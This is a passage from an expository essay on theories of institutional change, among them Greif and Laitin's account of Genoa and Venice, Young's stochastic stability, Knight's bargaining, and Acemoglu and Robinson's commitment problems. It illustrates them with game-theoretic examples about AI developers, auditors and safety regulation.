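| 7.5 | 0.69 | 10 | 9.83 | strict |
| 8 | 0.71 | 10 | 10.33 | lax |

Cooperation ends once T passes about 7.67. Compliance is perfect until then, so someone who recorded only behaviour might conclude that the institution was as strong as ever, even though the margin had been shrinking all along. Suppose money troubles make the developers less patient and δ falls to 0.55. Cooperation survives this if T is 5 but collapses if T is 7, and observers of the collapse will probably blame the money troubles.

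Greif and Laitin use a slightly different version, in which the extra gain from lapsing is constant and the benefit of cooperating rises or falls a little after each round of cooperation. If the benefit is falling and the players don't realise it, they cooperate until the condition fails, as in the table. If they do realise it, they never cooperate, because they can work out that cooperation must eventually stop. Nobody then has a reason to cooperate in the last round before it stops, or in the round before that, and so on back to the start. If the benefit is rising, foresight makes cooperation easier, since the players have more to lose later.

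This explanation of slow decay and sudden collapse thus depends on people not seeing the decay coming. Greif and Laitin think this is often realistic, and note that people who do see it coming may have options the model leaves out, such as redesigning the institution. The assumption might be less realistic for a few AI companies that watch each other closely than for a whole society. Still, each company could know how tempted it is and have only a vague idea of how tempted its rivals are.

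### Genoa and Venice

The main historical application is a comparison of two Italian trading cities. Around 1096 the people of Genoa formed a commune, governed by consuls from the leading clans. Each of the two strongest clans expected the other to seize the city by force if it could, and each held back because the other was armed. While this balance lasted, the clans worked together to expand trade.

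But as trade made Genoa richer, control of the city became more valuable. The clans bought land and fortified it, built networks of clients, and taught their members to be loyal to the clan and avenge insults to its honour. Each had good reason to do this given what it expected of the other, but together they made the peace more fragile.

From 1154, Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy. The threat gave Genoa's clans a reason to stay united, and they acquired overseas possessions and expanded their trade further. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away, leaving Genoa without a serious outside threat, as it had been before 1154. The city had been peaceful then, but this time it fell into a long civil war, with the worst fighting between 1189 and 1194.

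I find this the most persuasive part of the comparison because the city and the outside threat stayed roughly the same. Other things may have changed between 1154 and 1164, but the clans' greater wealth and military strength plausibly explain why the same conditions now led to war.

However, prosperity undermines cooperation only if it raises the value of seizing the city by a larger proportion than the value of sharing it. If trade had doubled T, R and P in the repeated game, the discount factor needed for cooperation would have stayed the same. Trade could well have raised the value of seizing the city more in Genoa, where a clan's share depended on its strength.

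In 1194 the emperor, who now needed Genoa's navy, used promises and threats to get the clans to accept a new system. They would hire an outsider, the *podestà*, for one year as military leader, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers and could side with one clan if the other tried to take over. He had reason to, because he received a large payment at the end of his term, and a clan that had won control would not need to pay him. He also had little to gain from destroying either clan, since his job depended on the balance between them. A committee drawn from the city's neighbourhoods, too large for any one clan to dominate, chose his successor.

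The system contained the rivalry for a while but did not remove it. The clans continued to arm. Families joined in *alberghi*, clan-like associations whose members took a common surname, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. The *popolo*, the residents outside the nobility, grew rich from overseas trade and became a faction of their own. Eventually one hired official and his soldiers could no longer keep the balance, and the system collapsed.

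Venice had a similar start. For centuries its clans fought over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. In the late eleventh century, Byzantine naval power declined and the Venetians had more to gain from working together. They developed a system in which each clan expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over.

The rules gave them reasons to do so. All the important clans in Venice, strong or weak, shared the profits of political cooperation. From 1032 advisory councils limited the Doge's power, and from 1172 he could not act against their advice. To choose a new Doge, the Venetians drew a committee of thirty by lot from the Great Council, followed by nine more rounds of lots and delegation. No family could have more than one member on a committee, and nobody could vote when a relative was under consideration.

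A Venetian clan therefore had little to gain by arming itself, and it had more to lose from somebody else seizing power as the city grew richer. Clan loyalties also seem to have weakened over time, which made the system safer. Both cities had institutions that were self-enforcing at first, but Greif and Laitin conclude that only Venice's were self-reinforcing.

Two cities are a small sample, and the comparison does not explain why their institutions differed to begin with. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice's clans may have been more equal in wealth and military strength, and that the city had a series of able leaders. If so, the initial equality, rather than the rules, may explain some of the later peace.

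The change of 1194 also shows how decay and deliberate reform can combine. Greif and Kingston list them as separate causes of institutional change. In Genoa the old balance had already failed, but it took an emperor to organise its replacement. The new system was still built around the existing clans and their rivalry.

### How small departures can tip a population

In the theories so far, people change their behaviour when they have a good reason to. The economist H. Peyton Young showed in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) that a convention can also break down because people occasionally depart from it for no good reason. In his model, people play a coordination game many times with different partners. Each player knows only some of what others have done recently and usually chooses the best reply to that, but occasionally makes a mistake.

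Most mistakes have no lasting effect. But if enough happen close together, other people will see them, and their best reply may change. If it does, they switch deliberately, which leads still more people to switch.

The same reasoning applies to a larger group of developers playing the assurance game. Suppose that each looks at ten others and finds strict rules worthwhile only if at least two-thirds of them are strict. If all are lax, seven of the ten would have to become strict by chance to make strict rules worthwhile, whereas if all are strict, only four would have to become lax to make them no longer worthwhile. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of switching, the probability that seven or more of the ten switch is about one in 12 million, while the probability that four or more switch is about one in a thousand. Over a very long period, the group will therefore be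 lax almost all the time.

Young calls an outcome like this stochastically stable. In simple symmetric games with two choices, the stochastically stable outcome is the equilibrium whose strategy is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. In the assurance game, a developer who thinks this can expect 2.5 from lax rules and 2 from strict rules. Young (2015) notes in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that the outcome this process favours need not be the best one for the group.

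A penalty of 1 reverses the result. The threshold is one-third, so four chance departures out of ten are enough to move the group out of laxity, and seven would be needed to bring it back. Any penalty above 0.5 favours strict rules in the long run. A penalty too small to eliminate the bad equilibrium can still affect how long the group spends in it.

But the long run may be very long. If developers reviewed their rules once a year, a one-in-a-thousand chance at each review would mean waiting about a thousand years. Random mistakes therefore seem unlikely to explain much in a young industry, unless they are far more common than this or tend to happen together.

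Norms can change faster in small groups. Young observes that in a village or a small profession, one prominent person may be able to start a new norm by setting a public example. Frontier AI may be closer to this case, since with only three rivals to watch and a penalty slightly above 1, a developer would need to see just one of them become strict. But prominent people also have more to lose if their example fails, so those best placed to change a norm may be the least willing to try. Young gives this as one reason duelling, which was entrenched among the upper classes, lasted so long.

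He expects a long period of stability followed by rapid change. In the early 1960s, the United States changed its pension rules so that people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 with essentially the same expected benefits, but retirements continued to cluster at 65 until well into the 1990s. Foot binding in China lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation. Laboratory experiments also produce sudden shifts. Andreoni and co-authors tested a threshold model that correctly predicted whether norms would change in 96 percent of their experimental societies.

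Parties can also depart from a convention deliberately, especially when they disagree about which convention is better. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) find that these departures don't always help the disadvantaged, because an unequal and inefficient convention can persist for long periods if the lower class is large enough relative to the elite.

### Can the equilibrium account be wrong?

Critics object that a scholar who already knows how a story ended can always find a game that ends that way. The scholar can conclude that the temptation must have stayed below 7.67 if cooperation lasted, or risen above it if cooperation collapsed. The folk theorem makes a fitting game easier to find because so many outcomes can be equilibria, and quasi-parameters add further freedom because something is always changing slowly. Elster (2000) titled his review of a book that included Greif's work on Genoa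 "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition".

Greif and Kingston reply that the approach makes falsifiable predictions, because it limits which institutions can exist in a given situation. A pattern of behaviour should not last if people would gain by abandoning it. This rules out some patterns, but it is a weak test when many others would pass.

Greif and Laitin accept that a model retains a "tautological residue" if its only support comes from the cases used to build it, and they propose testing it on other facts about the same societies. For example, if clan loyalties weakened in Venice and hardened in Genoa, marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice. They leave this test to others. They also acknowledge that they have not worked out which features make an institution reinforcing or undermining, which we would need to know to predict its future.

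Greif and Laitin make forecasts in their second comparison, between Nigeria and Estonia. In Nigeria, each state receives a share of the country's oil revenue, so groups gain by claiming to be distinct and demanding their own state. The country had three regions shortly after independence and thirty-six states by 1999. Greif and Laitin therefore expect tribal divisions to remain central to its politics. In Estonia, young Russian-speakers have good reasons to learn Estonian and assimilate, so they expect the divide between Russian-speakers and Estonians to gradually matter less, perhaps giving way to politics based on class. These predictions could prove wrong, although the second is hard to refute because its timeframe is only "the longer term".

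Young predicts patterns across many communities rather than which norm a particular community will have. If he is right, people within a community should behave more alike than their individual circumstances would suggest, while similar communities that have little contact may follow very different norms. Researchers can test these predictions with data, but the predictions are less useful for a single industry in a single country.

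For a single case, the best safeguard is to make the estimates in advance, as with transaction costs. For AI developers, we would want to estimate how much business a company could gain by skipping a safety test, how likely it thinks others would be to find out, and how much it cares about profits several years from now. If those estimates implied that cooperation should already have collapsed, but it had continued, that would count against the model.

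## How conflict over gains blocks or forces change

The two developers in the assurance game both prefer the strict equilibrium, so their only problem is trust. Many disputes over rules are harder because each side prefers a different equilibrium. Both sides may agree that any settled rule would be better than none and still fight over which one to adopt.

### Bargaining over the terms of an audit

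Jack Knight put such disputes at the centre of his theory. Institutions have collective benefits, which everyone who follows them shares, and distributive benefits, which go to some people more than others. Knight (1992), in *The Primary Importance of Distributional Conflict*, agrees with Elster that an institution's benefits explain it only if some mechanism connects the two. He looks for that mechanism in people's intentions, and people who bargain over a rule usually intend to get a good share of the benefits. His book *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) therefore treats institutions as a by-product of conflict over shares between people of unequal power.

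Suppose AI developers regularly hire outside auditors, but there is no custom yet for what the auditors may see. Under open terms, an auditor inspects the model and the company's internal records, while under closed terms it sees only the model's answers. If the two sides ask for different terms, they make no deal, so the auditor earns nothing and the developer earns 2 by selling its model unaudited. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

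| | **Auditor asks for open terms** | **Auditor asks for closed terms** |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer asks for open terms** | 3, 5 | 2, 0 |
| **Developer asks for closed terms** | 2, 0 | 4, 3 |

Open terms and closed terms are both equilibria. The pair's combined payoff is 8 under open terms and 7 under closed terms, but the developer prefers closed terms.

Each side has to decide whether to insist on the terms it prefers. Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that the auditor will ask for closed terms. Insisting on closed terms earns the developer 4p + 2(1 − p), and offering open terms earns it 2p + 3(1 − p), so it should insist if p is at least 1/3. By the same reasoning, the auditor should insist on open terms if it thinks there is at least a 3/8 chance that the developer will offer them.

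If each side starts by giving the other an even chance of yielding, both hold out and deals fall through. If both sides then lose confidence at the same pace as the failures mount, the auditors give way first. Once auditors expect developers to insist, closed terms are the best they can get, so closed terms become the custom even though they are worse for the two sides together.

The developers win because they lose less if the deal fails. Kingston and Caballero note that Knight focuses on differences in wealth as a source of bargaining power, which makes sense if a richer party can walk away more easily. Changing the law can also shift bargaining power. If developers could not sell unaudited models, a failed deal would leave them with 0, and they would need a confidence of 3/7, or about 43 percent, to hold out. They would then give way before the auditors, even though each set of terms would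 have the same joint value as before.

The weaker side can also force change after a custom has formed. Kingston and Caballero describe the political scientist Margaret Levi's argument that disadvantaged groups may "withdraw their consent" from an arrangement. In the original game, developers would switch to open terms if more than two-thirds of auditors refused closed ones. But an auditor who refuses alone earns 0 instead of 3, so the auditors need a way to act together.

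### Why nobody pays the losers

The auditor could try to buy better terms. Moving from closed to open terms raises the auditor's payoff by 2 and lowers the developer's by 1, so a payment of 1.5 to the developer would leave both better off. If they sign a contract, a court can enforce the payment.

The political Coase theorem extends this reasoning to politics: if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on efficient policies however power is divided among them, and then bargain over who gets what. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2003) argues that this fails because nobody can enforce the bargain. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2005) contrasts political bargains with a contract between a firm's owner and manager, who can sign it because they expect the state to enforce it impartially. If the manager believed that the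 state would always side with the owner, the contract would be worth little to him. In a bargain over who controls the state, whoever ends up in control would also have to enforce the deal.

In the audit bargain, the agency and the cloud company together gain 15 and spend 4 on negotiations, so they can promise the developer at most 11. The developer loses 6, so it accepts a promise of x only if qx ≥ 6, where q is the probability it assigns to their keeping the promise. Even a promise of 11 is therefore enough only if q is at least 6/11, or about 0.55.

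| **Developer's confidence that it will be paid** | **Smallest promise it accepts** | **What the winners keep if they pay** |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 5 |
| 75% | 8 | 3 |
| 60% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | they cannot afford it |

If the developer thinks the chance of being compensated is below 55 percent, it will veto a rule that would leave the three parties better off by 5 in total. Doubt also raises the compensation needed for a deal. At 60 percent, the winners must offer 10 to cover the developer's loss of 6, even if they fully intend to pay.

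The winners could pay the developer in advance, but they would then have to trust it not to take the money and use its influence to have the rule repealed or weakened. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the award to Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, describes both problems. An elite that promises reform has reason to go back on its word afterwards, and reformers who promise to compensate the elite have no reason to pay once it has given up power.

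Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson illustrate this with rulers who negotiated their exit. In January 1986, the Reagan administration persuaded Haiti's dictator, Jean-Claude Duvalier, to go into exile, and the White House announced his departure. The next day he changed his mind because he was unsure that anyone would protect him. Chile's Augusto Pinochet accepted defeat in a plebiscite because the constitution shielded him from prosecution as a senator, and he became vulnerable only when he left the country.

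The white minority that ruled Rhodesia tried to protect its position through guarantees in the constitution of independent Zimbabwe. Whites were 2–3 percent of the population but secured 20 percent of the seats in the legislature for seven years. The constitution also banned land reform for ten years and required compensation for it after that. Robert Mugabe's government abolished the reserved seats in 1987, at the first opportunity, and amended the constitution in 1990 to allow land redistribution. The guarantees lasted about as long as their written terms, and whites no longer had the power to renew them.

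Compensating for the direct loss from a reform may also not be enough. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that elites judge an economic change partly by how it affects their power, because their income comes from that power. For example, the agency might learn enough from audits to impose a second rule later, and the developer would lose another 3. The developer now needs compensation for a total loss of 9, so it agrees only if its confidence in the largest promise is at least 9/11, or about 0.82.

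### Promises that enforce themselves

A promise can hold without a court if the person who breaks it loses something. Suppose that the figures in the audit bargain are yearly, so the audit rule gives the winners g = 15 every year and costs the developer 6, and ignore the cost of negotiating. The winners pay the developer t at the end of each year. If they ever fail to pay, the developer uses its veto to bring back the old rule for good. With a discount factor δ, withholding the payment saves t now and loses g − t in every later year, so the winners pay if

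t ≤ δ(g − t) / (1 − δ), which simplifies to t ≤ δg.

With a discount factor of 0.7, they can credibly promise up to 10.5 a year without an outside enforcer, which is more than enough.

Now suppose that each year there is a chance k that the developer permanently loses its veto, after which the winners can keep the rule without paying. The limit becomes t ≤ δ(1 − k)g. If k is one-half, the largest credible payment is 5.25, less than the developer's cost of 6. The deal fails, even though the developer still has its veto today and the joint gain is unchanged.

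Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such bargains are possible but doubt that they achieve much in politics. The bargains require patience, and people who are unsure of keeping their power have little reason to be patient. In a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem* found that outcomes generally improved as players gained more ways to commit themselves, including when commitment meant redistributing political power.

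### Why a temporary threat can end in votes

People who would lose from a change and can veto it worry about what will happen after they give up the veto. People whose power is temporary have the same worry about what will happen when it ends, so they have a reason to demand a say in future rules instead of a favour today.

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, imagine a country where the poor have no vote but can threaten a revolution, especially during a crisis. The rich can try to buy them off with redistribution, but the poor know that the threat will soon pass and that the payments may then stop. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, traces this risk to changes in citizens' ability to organise. When that ability falls, the elite reconsiders what it needs to pay.

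Suppose the country produces 100 a year, of which the elite takes 60 and the citizens 40. A revolution would permanently destroy 40 of this yearly output and leave the citizens with the rest. The citizens can revolt only in a crisis, which comes in one year out of fifty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a revolution is worth 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 to them. If the elite instead gives them all income in every crisis year and 40 in every other year, that is worth only about 471 to them. No temporary concession is large enough, so the citizens revolt and the elite loses everything.

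The vote can prevent this. If an elected government would give the citizens 65 a year and leave the elite 35, democracy is worth 650 to the citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue more generally that political institutions decide who benefits from today's policies and also regulate who will have power in the future.

If crises came every other year instead, the elite could keep control by paying citizens about 76 in each crisis. Citizens who can often threaten the elite may therefore get money rather than the vote, which may go to citizens who rarely can. This suggests that officials who expect to have only brief leverage over AI companies should care more about who writes the next audit rule than about what companies promise for this year.

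The argument assumes that the elite stops paying once the unrest ends. The citizens could threaten to revolt in the next crisis if it does, but in the example this threat is not enough, because the next crisis is on average fifty years away. If crises came once in ten years, an equally patient elite would do better to keep paying, provided it believed the threat. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation is therefore most convincing when the threat of revolt is serious but rare.

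The argument also needs voting rights to be harder to take back than money. Zimbabwe's reserved seats were a political right too, and they did not last. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, suggest that a right may also need many defenders. In their model, rulers can commit themselves to laws by sharing power more widely than they would later like, because more people then receive an income from the existing order and want to defend it. Seats reserved for a small minority have fewer such defenders than a right held by most of the population.

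The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after large popular mobilisations, as the theory predicts. Elites may also have reasons to share power other than a threat from below. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that part of an elite may gain from a wider franchise, because politicians who need more votes have to offer public goods instead of favours to a few. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) calls the threat of revolution perhaps the leading explanation, but in its own model the motive is the investment that secure rights would encourage. An elite from a minority identity group has weaker incentives to solve the commitment problem in that model.

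### Efficient institutions or social conflict

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson contrast their own "social conflict view" with the "efficient institutions view". Under the efficient institutions view, societies choose institutions by weighing total costs and benefits, so who holds power mainly affects how people divide the gains. Under the social conflict view, whoever holds power chooses the institutions that maximise their own income. These institutions may not be efficient, and a country can stay poor even when everybody knows which rules keep it poor.

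They credit North's 1981 model of the revenue-maximising ruler as the first systematic statement of this view in economics. They criticise North for blaming transaction costs without saying what those costs were, and they fill that gap with the commitment problem.

Their wider theory distinguishes two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from political institutions, such as a constitution that gives a king the right to tax. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise a revolt. Together these determine a society's economic rules, which then affect who gets rich and so who later has de facto power. This usually preserves the existing order, since the rich can pay to protect the rules that made them rich.

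Rules change when the balance of power shifts. In sixteenth-century England, the king had more de facto power than any other group. Atlantic trade and changes in the land market then enriched merchants and landowners, who became strong enough to challenge the crown. After the Civil War and the revolution of 1688, England had firmer property rights and tighter limits on the monarch. The country as a whole may have gained, but on this account the rules changed because the people who wanted new rules had become more powerful.

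The conflict view can become as circular as the efficiency view. A historian who judges a group's power by whether it got its way will always find that the powerful group won. Avoiding this would require measuring each side's wealth, votes and organisation before the dispute. Organisation is the hardest to measure, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that economists lack a satisfactory theory of when groups act together.

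### Vested interests and small steps

Besides creating opponents of reform, past agreements affect how effectively each side can bargain and which alternatives are feasible, according to Kingston and Caballero's summary of Libecap's account. Successful reform usually comes in small adjustments, because these are easier to agree on than a major change.

The audit bargain suggests a further reason. The parties could divide the rule into three steps, each of which gains the winners 5 and loses the developer 2, and the winners could compensate the developer after each step. The developer then risks only 2 at a time and can refuse to continue if it isn't compensated. It might accept this arrangement even if it wouldn't trust the winners to make up the full loss of 6 at once.

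But each step needs its own negotiation. A step produces a joint gain of 3, so small steps help only if each round of talks uses up less than that. The original round used up 4, and at that level no step would be worth taking. Small steps can also leave a reform half finished. An accounting firm that earns fees from the first step joins the groups with an interest in the status quo, and may lobby to keep that step as it is.

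### When an industry wants to be regulated

Developers may gain from regulation as well as lose from it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

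He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance business, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks and where railways carried goods over longer distances, and so faced less competition from trucks. Limits also tended to be higher where roads were better, as engineers concerned only with safety and wear would recommend, so interest-group pressure explained only part of the pattern.

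Small groups with a lot at stake have an advantage in this kind of politics. The economist Randall Holcombe argues, in Coase's terms, that people who can easily negotiate with each other agree on policies that maximise the value to their own group, often at the expense of everyone else. Coase's theorem then applies within the group but not to the public, which takes no part in the bargaining.

Consent to a rule can be voluntary even when people outside the agreement bear losses from it. Suppose that audits cost a large developer 6 but also keep out a new rival that would have taken 8 of its profits. The developer gains 2 and supports the rule without compensation. But its customers, who are not parties to the agreement, might lose 12 because they have fewer companies to choose from.

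### Does competition between lobbies limit the waste?

Stigler's colleague Gary Becker gave a more hopeful answer in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In his model, one group seeks a subsidy, another is taxed to pay for it, and both spend money and effort on political pressure. Taxes and subsidies distort people's choices, so the taxed group loses more than the recipients gain. As this net loss grows, the taxed group has more incentive to oppose the subsidy and the recipients have less incentive to seek it.

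In a simplified version, suppose a subsidy of s costs taxpayers s + s²/20, where the second term is waste. The next unit of subsidy then costs taxpayers about 1 + s/10 and brings the industry 1. If both groups turn their stakes into pressure equally well, taxpayers outweigh the industry at every level, and there is no subsidy. If taxpayers are only half as effective, the subsidy grows to 10, where the next unit costs them 2, and the waste is 5. If they are a quarter as effective, the subsidy reaches 30 and the waste 45.

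Competition limits the waste in each case, but how much depends heavily on how well the losers are organised. Becker recognised this, and his model depends on each group's effectiveness relative to the other. His argument is strongest for choices between two ways of making the same transfer. If cash costs taxpayers less than import quotas, they have reason to prefer it, and the industry can ask for a little more. But Stigler argued that cash attracts new firms that want a share of it, so an established industry may prefer a ban on new entrants, however wasteful the ban is for everyone else.

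Becker's reasoning also provides a way around the commitment problem. The winners gain 15 from the audit rule, and the developer loses 6. If each side applied pressure in proportion to its stake, the rule would pass without anyone having to promise compensation. But suppose the agency's 10 represents a benefit spread over millions of people, who barely notice their shares and apply pressure equal to only a twentieth of the total, or 0.5. Adding the cloud company's 5 gives 5.5 against the developer's 6, so the rule fails.

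Pressure also works only if someone can respond to it. If the law gives the developer a veto, the other two need its consent even if they outspend it many times over, and they can get that consent only by making a promise the developer believes.

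## Combined theories and how to tell the mechanisms apart

The rules account and the equilibrium account are compatible, and several scholars have merged them. The merged definition clarifies what an institution is, but only evidence about particular cases can show whether an institution changed because of a joint gain or a shift of power.

### Rules that describe an equilibrium

Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, define institutions as rules in equilibrium. People follow a pattern of behaviour that none of them would gain by abandoning alone, and they use a rule both to describe this pattern and to decide what to do.

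Their main example is a simple form of property. Two people each decide whether to use a piece of land. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both stay off, each gets 1. There are two equilibria in which only one person uses the land, but the two people are alike, so the payoffs don't determine which of them stays off.

They can solve this with a signal they can both see, such as who arrived first. Each follows the rule "use the land if you got there first, and otherwise stay off". A latecomer who broke the rule would get 0 instead of 1. If each person arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5, compared with 1 if each tosses their own coin to decide.

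Male speckled wood butterflies do much the same with patches of sunlight. When an intruder enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the occupant nearly always keeps the patch. Hindriks and Guala don't count this as an institution, because the butterflies can follow only this pattern. People can state a rule and invent a different one, such as taking turns.

The merged definition helps explain why a highway speed limit of 65 matters even though most drivers exceed it. Drivers and police use the written number to work out roughly what to expect of each other.

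The definition also excludes some equilibria. In the stag hunt, a standard assurance game, Hindriks and Guala count only the cooperative outcome as an institution, because a player who takes the safe option doesn't need to think about what the other will do. By that standard, two AI developers who are both lax have no institution between them. If they moved to strict rules, they would create an institution rather than change one.

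But the definition leaves open what drives change. When no one can gain by unilaterally departing from a rule, people may have adopted it because everyone gained or because the stronger side insisted on it.

### Vague rules and change from within

Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, argue that the merged theory inherits the equilibrium account's difficulty explaining change from within. They call this "endogeneity blindness" and attribute it to theorists' usual simplifying assumptions that the players are all alike, that no other institutions exist, and that everybody knows what the rule requires and follows it.

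Greif and Laitin's idea of self-undermining institutions is one way around the problem. Aydinonat and Ylikoski call it ingenious, but they think the explanations in the case studies depend mostly on historical details and would lose little without the formal models.

They put more weight on the vagueness of rules. Rule writers cannot foresee every case, and removing ambiguity takes time and money. Opponents may agree on a text only because each side can read it in its own way. The people who apply the rule then have to decide what it means, and a series of these decisions can change the rule without an amendment. People also learn informal rules from a few examples, so they may agree about ordinary cases and disagree about unusual ones. Aydinonat and Ylikoski compare the result to dialects growing apart.

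Their best example is a model of the European Union by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier. Member states write the EU's treaties, but the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission apply them. Each body tries to increase its share of legislative power by bargaining over what ambiguous passages mean, and their bargains become informal practice. At the next treaty negotiation, the member states can write the practice into the treaty or try to abolish the practice. If they can't agree, the practice stays.

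This explains how small changes accumulate, but either mechanism can operate through vague rules. If a law requires that auditors get "adequate access", officials and developers might agree on a reading that closes a gap nobody had foreseen. A powerful developer might also insist on a reading that lets auditors see very little.

### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

Participants can also break rules openly. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) treats an institution as the subset of physically possible moves that its rules permit. Designers choose this subset before they know exactly what circumstances will arise. Once the circumstances are known, participants can follow the rules, revise them through an agreed procedure, or make a forbidden move and see whether others accept it. The paper is an early draft, and its model does not yet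 predict which of these options participants will choose.

One of their examples is Thomas Reed, Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In January 1890 the minority Democrats were holding up business by demanding attendance counts and then refusing to answer to their names, so the House appeared to lack a quorum. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016) describes a vote on 30 January in which 163 members voted and 165 Democrats were present but silent. Reed had the doors locked and told the clerk to count the silent members as present. The House's rules did not allow this, but the majority supported him, and on 14 February the House wrote the practice into its rules.

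Muthoo and Shepsle caution that rule breaking is neither necessary nor sufficient for reform. Legislatures often amend a constitution that nobody has violated, and they may keep a rule for years while members regularly ignore it. A company's breach of its own safety policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy will change.

### Four forms of gradual change

Political scientists who study history have classified the ways in which institutions change gradually. Streeck, in *Introduction*, a 2005 chapter written with Kathleen Thelen, complains that scholars tend to understate how much has changed or to treat every change as a minor adjustment. Four forms are especially common:

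- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones. In 1958 a Conservative government added life peers to Britain's House of Lords, a largely hereditary chamber.
- Drift leaves a rule unchanged while its effect changes. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 against women wearing trousers, which was still in force in 2010 although nobody had tried to apply it for a long time.
- Conversion puts an old rule to a new use. As the US economy industrialised, a broader reading of the constitution's clause on interstate commerce gave the national government more power at the expense of the states.
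- Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. In 1787 delegates in Philadelphia scrapped the Articles of Confederation, under which many decisions had needed unanimity, and wrote a new constitution. (Displacement can also be slower than this.)

Hindriks and Guala's work helps to explain how conversion is possible. They split the property rule into two parts: whoever occupies land first owns it, and whoever owns land may use it. People can change one part and leave the other alone. The US government's power over interstate commerce stayed in the text of the Constitution, while more things came to count as interstate commerce. Legislators could convert an audit rule in the same way, by keeping the auditors' powers and changing who counts as an auditor.

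Small steps can add up to a large change in an institution. Mahoney and Thelen point out in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that the early Labour Party wanted to abolish the House of Lords. It never did, but a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, and a later Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers. The Lords, once a chamber of aristocrats, eventually became a significant defender of civil liberties.

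Mahoney and Thelen favour explanations based on power. They see institutions mainly as ways of distributing resources, and argue that institutions last only as long as the people who benefit keep mobilising support. But the four forms describe how a change happened, so people can use them without accepting this view of why it happened. For example, the life peerages might have been a repair to an ageing chamber or a concession that made abolition less likely. Even drift can serve one side's interests, because a group that would lose a vote on repealing a rule may only need to block updates until the rule stops mattering.

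### Five observations that separate the mechanisms

We can't tell what caused a change from its form or from the definition of an institution, so we need observations that the efficiency and conflict mechanisms predict differently.

| **Observation** | **Efficiency mechanism predicts** | **Conflict mechanism predicts** |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the change? | The old rule became more costly, or people learned that it was costlier than they had thought | One side gained votes, money, allies or a better alternative to a deal |
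| Did it follow the failure or a change in who holds power? | It followed the failure, whoever was in power | It followed the change of power, even if the failure was old or there had been none |
| Does the new rule address the failure? | Yes, and it contains little else | Only as far as this suits the winners, who may add unrelated terms |
| Did the winners compensate the losers or outvote them? | They compensated them, or nobody lost much | They outvoted them, or paid only those who could block the change |
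| Does the rule survive a change of power-holder? | Yes, while the problem it solves remains | No, unless the winners have made it hard to repeal |

The trigger for a reform can suggest a different mechanism from its timing. Suppose an AI model causes serious harm and the legislature does nothing for two years. A party that has always wanted audits then wins an election and passes an audit law. Everyone may cite the harm as the reason, but the timing suggests that the election made the difference. If the same legislature had passed the law after two years, we could infer less from the delay, because agreeing on a reform takes time even when everyone gains.

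We can test whether a rule addresses a failure by asking whether it would have prevented or exposed that failure had it already been in force. Reed's rule passes easily, since members can no longer prevent a quorum by staying silent. But several rules may fix the same failure, and the stronger side may choose the one that suits it best.

Compensation is good evidence of a joint gain, because winners will not willingly give up more than they expect to gain. A lack of compensation is weaker evidence against one, since a rule can bring a joint gain even if nobody compensates the losers. Reed's majority got its rule by winning a vote and offered the minority nothing, but the House as a whole may still have been better off once it could do business.

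Survival takes the longest to observe, and a rule can survive even if most people opposed it at the start. Shepsle draws on an argument by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik that people who don't know who will gain from a change may reject it, even though most of them would benefit. Suppose 40 out of 100 legislators know they will each gain 2 from a new rule. Of the other 60, 15 will gain 2 and 45 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 60 expects to lose 0.25, so the rule fails by 60 votes to 40. If somebody imposed the rule anyway, 55 legislators would discover that they had gained and would vote to keep it, so the rule could survive after the side that imposed it lost power.

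### When one event fits both mechanisms

The mechanisms are hard to tell apart mainly because a public failure can reveal a defect, change what people expect of each other and strengthen one side, all at once. In 1917 a small group of US senators blocked President Wilson's proposal to arm merchant ships against the German navy. They could do this because ending a debate required unanimous consent. After a public outcry, the Senate adopted a new procedure for closing debate. The episode exposed a defect in the rule, but it also gave reformers reason to expect support and probably weakened the senators who wanted to keep obstructing. We would therefore have expected the new procedure under either mechanism.

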